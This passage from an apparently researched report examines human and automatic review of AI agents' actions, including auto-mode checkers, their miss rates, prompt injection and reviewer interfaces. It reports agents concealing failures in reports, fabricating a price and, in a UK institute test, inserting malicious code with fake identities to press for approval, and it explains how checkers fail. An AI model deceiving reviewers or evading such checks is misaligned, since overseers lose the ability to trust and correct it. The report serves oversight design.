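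Some cases can leave the last group if the system first changes the action, for example by removing a card number from an outgoing message or capping the size of a payment. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) includes this as a separate outcome, "sanitize".

### Writing rules when people disagree about risk

A rule such as "send risky actions to the reviewer" does not specify which actions are risky. Turan had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the same rule would send the reviewer 80 actions under the cautious reading and 38 under the pragmatic one. For Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25, reliability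 would stay above 70 per cent throughout with the shorter queue but fall to its minimum with the longer one.

AI personas are a weak substitute for people, but people also disagree with one another. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should simply act was 0.543 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on which of the four responses was right was 0.437.

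Much of the disagreement about which actions need review seems to be about how much risk is acceptable. Better information won't settle that, so somebody in the company has to decide and write down a rule. The rule should use facts that a computer or a new employee can check, such as the amount, the recipient and whether a backup exists. For example, "Ask before any refund over 200 euros, or any refund to an account that did not pay for the order" depends much less on the temperament of whoever applies it than "ask before risky refunds".

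Agents can follow such rules. Pochampally gave three models written policies and tested them on made-up cases where the policy determined the answer. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should have acted and cases where they should have asked, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent. The few errors were unnecessary questions. Real policies have more gaps than these did, so a company would still want software outside the agent to enforce the most important limits.

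Before relying on a rule, the company can have several people apply it to the same past cases and see where they disagree. Sufi checked 148 of the draft reversibility labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and matched the draft on 75. The new rating was stricter in 67 of the other 73 cases. The differences came partly from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen a change and who would carry out the recovery. Stating these assumptions in the rule would reduce disagreement.

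Disagreement also limits how precisely anyone can score a guard. The majority view of Turan's personas matched Turan's own labels 74 per cent of the time. A "miss" by those labels may just reflect a different tolerance for risk, so small differences between two guards' scores mean little.

### What triggers a review

Luo and Leon-Garcia distinguish three triggers for a review: a checkpoint set in advance, a system that detects unusual behaviour or rising cost, and a request from the agent.

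**Fixed checkpoints** are predictable and easy to audit. Some depend on the action, like the 200-euro rule, and others on how long the agent has been working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But a checkpoint covers only what its author foresaw. It can also miss harm from a sequence of individually permitted actions, as when an agent reads a customer database and then writes to someone outside the company.

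A rule for pausing an agent can take into account some of what the agent has already done. Waghmare and Sufi applied several rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs, including 29 in which they could identify the harmful action that planted text had led the agent to take. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have paused 18 of the 29. A second rule also paused actions that could send data out, including opening a web page, once the agent had read something. It would have paused all 29, and it added nine pauses to the 1,895 that the first rule produced in 1,209 harmless runs. It caught the 11 extra cases only because it treated opening a web page as a way for data to leak. A rule that paused only severe actions would have cut the pauses in harmless runs to 1,087, but it would have paused 9 of the 29.

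**Triggers on patterns or cost** can catch problems that can't be seen in any single action. They need some history first, so part of the harm may already have happened. If the shop set a daily limit of 1,000 euros in refunds per delivery address, five refunds of 180 euros would go through and the sixth would go to the clerk. A fraudster who claimed 180 euros a week would never reach the limit, and neither would a single wrong refund of 900 euros. These triggers can also raise false alarms when business is unusual for innocent reasons, such as a bad batch of lamps.

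**Requests from the agent** can cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, if the agent notices that it is uncertain. Agents are often bad at this. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the best models completed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found large differences between models in when they pass a decision to a person, so replacing the model can change how many decisions reach the reviewer even if the company's rules stay the same.

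Agents may also ask less often at work than in a test. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what an agent should do, then had them carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when doing the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause is unclear. But a company that tests an agent only by asking it about hypothetical actions could badly overestimate how often it will ask during real work.

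Making an action irreversible cut the rate at which the models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, but making its result visible to other people had almost no effect. Although this finding rests on a small set of scenarios, it is a reason to put a fixed checkpoint on messages that could do harm instead of relying on the agent to ask.

Because the triggers miss different cases, a company will often want all three, and each one adds to the review queue. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype with several kinds of trigger and ran it on a supply-chain task. On average, a run made about 32 tool calls and paused for review 9.3 times. A script approved every request, so the test measured the volume of review but not its quality.

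### Several agents, one reviewer

Running more agents multiplies the number of cases sent to a reviewer. If each agent sends ten cases an hour, one agent uses up a reviewer's capacity of 25 cases in two and a half hours, while five agents use it up in half an hour.

Some people already run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports on users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the week to 11 June 2026. Among users at OpenAI, 28.6 per cent had five or more agents running at the same time at some point that week, and only 10.7 per cent never ran more than one. Outside the company, about two thirds of users ran no agents in parallel. OpenAI's staff are not typical, but they show what a reviewer's job may look like where agents are cheap and familiar.

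When several agents need the same person, the best routing for each agent may not be the best overall, because one agent's question delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled agents that lack some information and can search for it, ask the shared person or do other work in the meantime. They proved that no policy that considers each task in isolation is always optimal. On 864 synthetic cases, a method that estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other reduced a combined measure of waiting, searching and interruption by 18 to 31 per cent on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it doesn't show whether better coordination would catch more errors.

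A company may relax its routing rules when its agents produce more cases than its reviewers can handle. Wang and colleagues mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass cases to staff when staffing is tight. That may be sensible for questions about a booking, but for harmful actions it would mean less review on the busiest days and more risk for customers.

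*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends protecting the reviewer's capacity instead. The company sets a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk and each period. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The company then sees the burden of review as lost output or extra wages. If it overloaded reviewers, it wouldn't see that burden until something went wrong. The report doesn't give a number for the maximum, and Turan's 25 is an assumption, so each company would have to measure its own.

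### A routing tool at Nuro

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving vehicle company Nuro, built a prototype that split an agent's actions in this way, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story published by Anthropic. Before Claude Code carried out an action, the prototype sent it to a small AI model, which approved the routine ones, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Nuro's engineers hated sitting through approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them switch the checks off.

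If an agent proposed 400 actions in a day, a tool like this would send about 40 of them to the reviewer. Whether that would improve safety depends on how many harmful actions the small model passed as routine and how many of the 40 the reviewer judged correctly. Vorwerck gives neither figure. Zhou shelved the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode, so the prototype is evidence that such a split is practical, but not that it catches errors.

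Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, outright. Zhou now uses auto mode for all his coding, often with three or four sessions open at once, but he still checks work that affects other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, similarly configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

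## When an automatic check should replace the person

Auto mode, which made Zhou's prototype redundant at Nuro, leaves people out of most decisions. When the checker, a second AI model, blocks an action, the agent often finds another way to continue without asking anyone. By November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

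Claude Code applies fixed rules first. If the user or the company has written a rule that allows an action, forbids it or requires a prompt, that rule usually determines what happens. Claude Code then allows actions that only read, along with most edits to files in the project folder. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the checker.

The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue persuasively that a deletion is safe. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them (prompt injection). Anthropic accepts that this leaves the checker with less information. For example, if the user never mentioned job "abc123", the checker can't determine whether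 the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

The check has a quick first stage that blocks when in doubt and a second stage that reasons at more length about whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate (the share of harmful actions that the check allows) from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

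The default rules block actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing live systems, switching off logging and sending sensitive data outside the company. The user can lift many of these blocks by naming both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a shared history of the code, because it doesn't name the branch. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as permission.

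The checker is designed never to waive some rules, which Anthropic calls hard denies. One covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a hard deny is still an instruction to a model. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the company's settings, which blocks the action before it reaches the checker.

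When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the action. The pause stops an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden, but it doesn't prevent a single harmful action that the checker allows. It also gives a difficult case to someone who may not have looked at a prompt for hours.

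### Codex starts from a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex has a similar check, Auto-review, but relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the check as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the checker acts only when the agent asks to go outside the sandbox.

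*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review allowed 713 and denied 7, and the agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials. Users therefore had 3 interruptions instead of 720.

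Codex's checker, unlike Claude Code's, usually receives the results of the agent's earlier actions and can look up missing facts. This helps it identify what a command will affect but exposes it to more planted text. It denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox.

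### What the field results can show

Anthropic's main evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

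These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 20 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 20. If they also flagged 300 harmless manual sessions and 810 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. The systems might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because those sessions run longer, or because a blocked attempt looks alarming in the record.

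The users may have differed too. Auto mode was optional at the time, and Anthropic had told users that it was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed that advice kept manual approval for live systems, where the most serious harm can happen. The bias could also run the other way, if people chose auto mode for long and risky jobs. To measure the effect of the mode, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to auto mode or manual approval at random and check a sample of all the sessions for harm.

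Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check, and then retested with others that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could not tune the check to them. On these, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work.

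Anthropic commissioned another outside test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models even with permission checks bypassed. The checker therefore had almost nothing left to prevent, so the result is better evidence that the models resist attacks than that the checker stops them.

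### When the request leaves out the limits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates than Anthropic's 17 per cent on tasks where the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 such tasks, and 81 per cent of the actions that went too far got through. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the checker, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Among the actions that did reach it, the checker missed 70.3 per cent of those that went too far and blocked 31.9 per cent of those within bounds. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different workload.

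In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but did not say whose. The benchmark's answer key allowed deleting only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

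Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and submitted the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
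| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated in the request, none proposed an action that went too far in 384 runs. Adding a sentence to the request therefore did more than the checker, because it prevented harmful proposals. However, the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, and the added limits came from its answer key, whereas a company's own rules would have gaps.

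These results show that a person can still contribute knowledge that a checker lacks. The user could have recognised the colleague's files at an approval prompt, but no checker could have known about a limit that the user had not stated. That advantage disappears if the user approves without reading, and it is smaller for a reviewer who did not write the request.

Some of the remaining errors instead came from the checker approving actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but not high-risk. In one run with the limits stated, the Codex checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually with a comment that the effect was small or reversible. Whether low risk can make up for missing permission is a policy question, and a company that cares about the answer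 has to write it into the rules.

### Errors that the agent and the checker share

A checker adds little if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the agent. Claude Code uses one Claude model to check another, and in Yang and colleagues' test Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simpler version of the problem, in which two models judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

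p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4 per cent of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the share is 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2 per cent. Cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

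Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern among 15 models, using two methods to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A company should therefore not give up much accuracy to use a checker from another developer. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

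A different model can still notice different problems. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the problems found by two reviewers overlapped by 52.2 per cent when both used the same model and by 37 to 46 per cent when they used different ones. But in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed one another's code, and none reliably told wrong code from correct code. Lenient models accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong programs, and strict ones rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

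A checker that can't see the agent's explanations can't adopt the agent's mistaken reasoning, but both still work from the same request, and both can be misled if it is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same set of actions. With the original requests, the models together missed 58 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, and even the model that best distinguished these from in-scope actions missed 29 per cent. Stating the limits cut the combined miss rate to 9 per cent, and also showing the models the results of earlier actions cut it to 2 per cent. For this kind of error, giving the checker better information matters more than choosing one from another model family.

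### Replace approval, restrict the agent or support the reviewer

Anthropic holds that an automatic check should replace most approval of single actions. The tester study supports this for people who click through prompts, though Anthropic concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Whether a company would benefit therefore depends on how well its own reviewers perform. A check that misses 17 per cent would be much better than the testers but worse than a clerk who misses 2 wrong refunds out of 20.

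Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, prefers fixed limits to protections that rely on AI. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asks for a sandbox by default and objects that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature". For example, in Yang and colleagues' data, Claude Code's checker processed the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

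That remainder matters more against an attacker than against an accident, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried in ten separate sessions would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In August 2026, weeks after Anthropic published its finding that none of 720 attempts had succeeded, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way past auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with him that only a sandbox is safe where an attack is likely.

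Restricted credentials, like a sandbox, limit what an agent can do. The shop could give its agent a payment key that refunds at most 200 euros at a time and 2,000 euros a day, and only to the card that paid for the order. An attacker who fully controlled the agent still could not exceed those limits. But the key would allow a 180-euro refund on a fraudulent claim, so a person or another system still has to judge whether the claim is valid.

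Sandboxes have similar gaps. An agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, as Anthropic warns, and it can damage any project it can modify. Many rules also depend on meaning, which a fixed limit can't assess. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules people had written for Claude Code and estimated that built-in controls could enforce at most 16.6 per cent of them. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains. Overly tight limits can also backfire. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switched to full access or wrote rules that let almost anything run.

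Fixed limits and an automatic checker can be used together. OpenAI requires its own staff's Codex agents to work in a sandbox, with a network policy that blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and it also uses Auto-review. The fixed limits cap the damage from a wrong judgement, and the checker handles distinctions that can't be written as fixed limits.

Mitchell and colleagues want people to remain central, with automatic checks supplementing human review by verifying properties "that do not require judgement". Auto mode goes well beyond that, because deciding whether a user has consented to a deletion takes judgement. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of a flexible agent's possible failures in advance, so someone has to assess its actions as it works. They reply to the objection that better-aligned models will make such oversight obsolete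 by saying that the objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible or desirable, because different users want conflicting things and people learn from failures.

The high miss rates on ambiguous tasks support doubts about automatic judgement, but they don't show that a person at an approval prompt would do better. The case for keeping people central is stronger for plans, where users' knowledge of what they meant is most useful and where Claude Code's users do push back.

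An automatic check should replace the person when actions come too fast for a person to read carefully, written rules state what the agent may touch, fixed limits keep the harm from a missed error small, and the check catches more errors than the company's own reviewers do on similar cases. Small refunds made through a payment key with a spending cap could meet those conditions. An irreversible change to the shop's customer database would not, however good the check was, because a missed error could do too much harm.

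### What the check leaves to people

An automatic check still needs people to write its rules. Auto mode treats any destination the company hasn't listed as external, so an incomplete list leads to needless blocks. A developer's own exception can also override one of the company's softer blocks, which is another reason to put absolute limits in deny rules. When a checker handles many harmless requests, OpenAI advises companies to make narrow changes to the sandbox instead of teaching the checker to approve them. For example, allowing one test command is safer than allowing every command that starts with "python".

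People also have to judge the finished work. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the completed changes. The checker assesses whether the agent may edit a page, but a permitted edit can still contain the wrong price. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). If the same people review them, some of their work has moved from answering approval prompts to reviewing finished changes.

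Even in auto mode, a company can keep high-stakes decisions with a person by writing rules that force an approval prompt for particular commands. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A person has to review the automatic check's decisions. A log of blocked actions reveals needless blocks, but any harmful actions the check missed are among those it allowed, so the reviewer needs to sample those too. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were right or how many harmful actions got through.

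Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) proposes repeating outside tests when a new version of a checker appears. An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why an upgrade needs testing. When they replaced Claude Code's checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of out-of-scope actions missed fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of 224 authorised actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

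## What the reviewer is shown, and in what order

When an automatic check leaves a decision to a person, the designer of the review screen chooses how much that person judges at once, from a single command to a plan for a whole task. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action.

Anthropic thinks the gap suggests that people scrutinise plans more closely and often approve single actions by reflex. This is plausible, because users can compare a plan with what they wanted, but they can judge a command only if they know what it will do. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when changes are easy, while an approval prompt interrupts the work. But part of the gap would exist even if users read everything with equal care, because most single actions are harmless.

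A user may also reject a plan that contains no error because they would rather have the work done in a different order. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), seven of the 12 employees of a large technology firm who used a web-browsing agent added personal preferences at the planning stage. Neither of Anthropic's figures is a catch rate, because the company doesn't report how many of the plans or actions were wrong.

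Reviewing a plan is probably the better way to check whether the agent has understood the request. The plan can't show how well the agent will carry out the work, so someone may still have to check the result.

### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Most had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents several times a week. Twelve worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, so the results may partly reflect one company's habits.

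The developers described four kinds of oversight work. Before giving an agent a task, they set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete. They then drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into parts small enough to test separately. They could also watch the agent's log as it ran and step in, but they rarely did. They talked most about reviewing the finished work.

That review is slow. The developers had not written the code, so they had to work out what it did. Whenever the agent fixed something, they felt they had to reread everything in case other parts had changed. To cope, they took shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues regard as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews don't measure how often a shortcut lets an error through, but other studies show how each can fail.

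Some developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do. One looked only at the plan and the result, and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Reviewing this way can miss errors when the agent departs from the plan or carries out a sensible step badly. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge answers that the web-browsing agent had already produced. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants judged 39 per cent of the wrong answers correctly when they saw the agent's steps as a flowchart, and 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference.

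Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers use an agent to write six short Python functions each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

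One of these functions had to calculate what a customer owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not have.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but in 23 tasks it was generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may well check the code against the same misunderstanding. In 35 tasks the programmers produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in 5 of those they did not recognise what it meant. Reviewers therefore need help to see which requirement nobody has tested, and a screen that merely urges them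 to check more may do little.

The developers in the interviews also skimmed logs, code and summaries for anything that looked odd. Skimming fails when an error is small or the text itself is wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant who was ordering food read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made one up for six participants, three of whom noticed.

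Finally, developers tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know, where reviewers are least able to spot mistakes. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Another developer in the interviews gave two agents the same task and was reassured when they agreed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because different models often make the same errors.

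### What a reviewer needs to see

A usable evidence package, meaning the information a reviewer needs to judge one case, has five parts:

- **The requested goal**, in the words of the person who asked. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of agent failures, argues that screens should present an agent's work in terms of what the user expected, not as a raw log.
- **The exact change**, such as the lines of code that differ or the amount and the account to be credited. If the reviewer has seen an earlier version, the screen should mark what has changed since, so that they don't have to read everything again.
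- **The effects and whether anyone can reverse them**, including when the action takes effect, who can undo it and until when.
- **Source records that the agent did not supply.** Ordinary software can fetch the order from the shop's database or show the actual contents of the cart.
- **What remains uncertain**, including the agent's assumptions and anything it looked for but did not find. The screen should separate missing information from information that contradicts the proposal.

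The package should be short and link directly to the details. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the agent's full log repetitive and hard to return to after a break, but they felt lost when a summary had no link to the steps behind it.

Many approval screens show only the agent's own summary, which is weak evidence because it comes from the same system that may have made a mistake. If the agent has misread the price of a lamp, its summary will probably state the wrong price confidently. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports or gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions. They argue that a human in the loop helps only if the human "can independently see into the loop".

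A third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that a better-organised summary does not solve this. Twelve new participants judged answers with either the ordinary log or an improved display, which listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the log. They identified wrong answers faster with the improved display (in 230 seconds on average, down from 271), but their overall accuracy was 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent with the ordinary log. They were also more confident when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

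The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own log, so the ticks were wrong wherever the log was wrong. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. With 12 participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain, but the same risk applies to the refund queue, where a tick beside "damage confirmed" might mean only that the agent had written those words.

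Independent evidence matters even more if an agent is trying to get something approved. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). A human maintainer caught the code and refused it, according to the institute's statement, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

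### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

The order of the evidence also matters. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. On an approval screen, the reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the agent's, wait for the proposal to appear, or give a reason for the decision.

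The experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied these designs to AI advice. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer, with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of cases.

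Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made a decision and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI. The table shows which ingredient people removed when the AI was wrong.

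| What participants saw | Chose correctly | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people still did much better on these meals without the AI. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people removed the correct ingredient in 57 per cent of cases with a forcing design, 56 per cent with the AI but no forcing design, and 42 per cent with no AI. The gain on wrong suggestions must therefore have come with a small loss on right ones. This tradeoff could suit a review step meant to stop harmful errors, because wrongly questioning a good proposal usually does less harm than letting a bad one through.

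Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment is not evidence that recording a judgement first works better than a delay. The AI in the experiment was wrong about a quarter of the meals, but only 2 per cent of the proposals in the shop's refund queue were wrong. Clerks who almost always find that the agent agrees with them might start entering their first judgement carelessly.

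The better participants did when the AI was wrong, the less they tended to trust and like the system they had used. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. A company that chooses its approval screen based on reviewers' preferences could therefore choose one that leads them to catch fewer errors. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to tolerate more of this friction than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems.

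### Newer tests of forced thinking

Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by having 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a seeded error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

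People who identified an assumption accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with the group that considered a failed step, not with the group that clicked "Proceed". However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were about half as high with the assumption prompt as with no prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either question is better than none.

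Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful design, though it did not give the best results, which is another reason not to choose a design by its ratings. All the groups had read the plan and the draft and given a first opinion before the questions appeared, so the experiment tested revised opinions rather than judgements formed before seeing the AI's answer.

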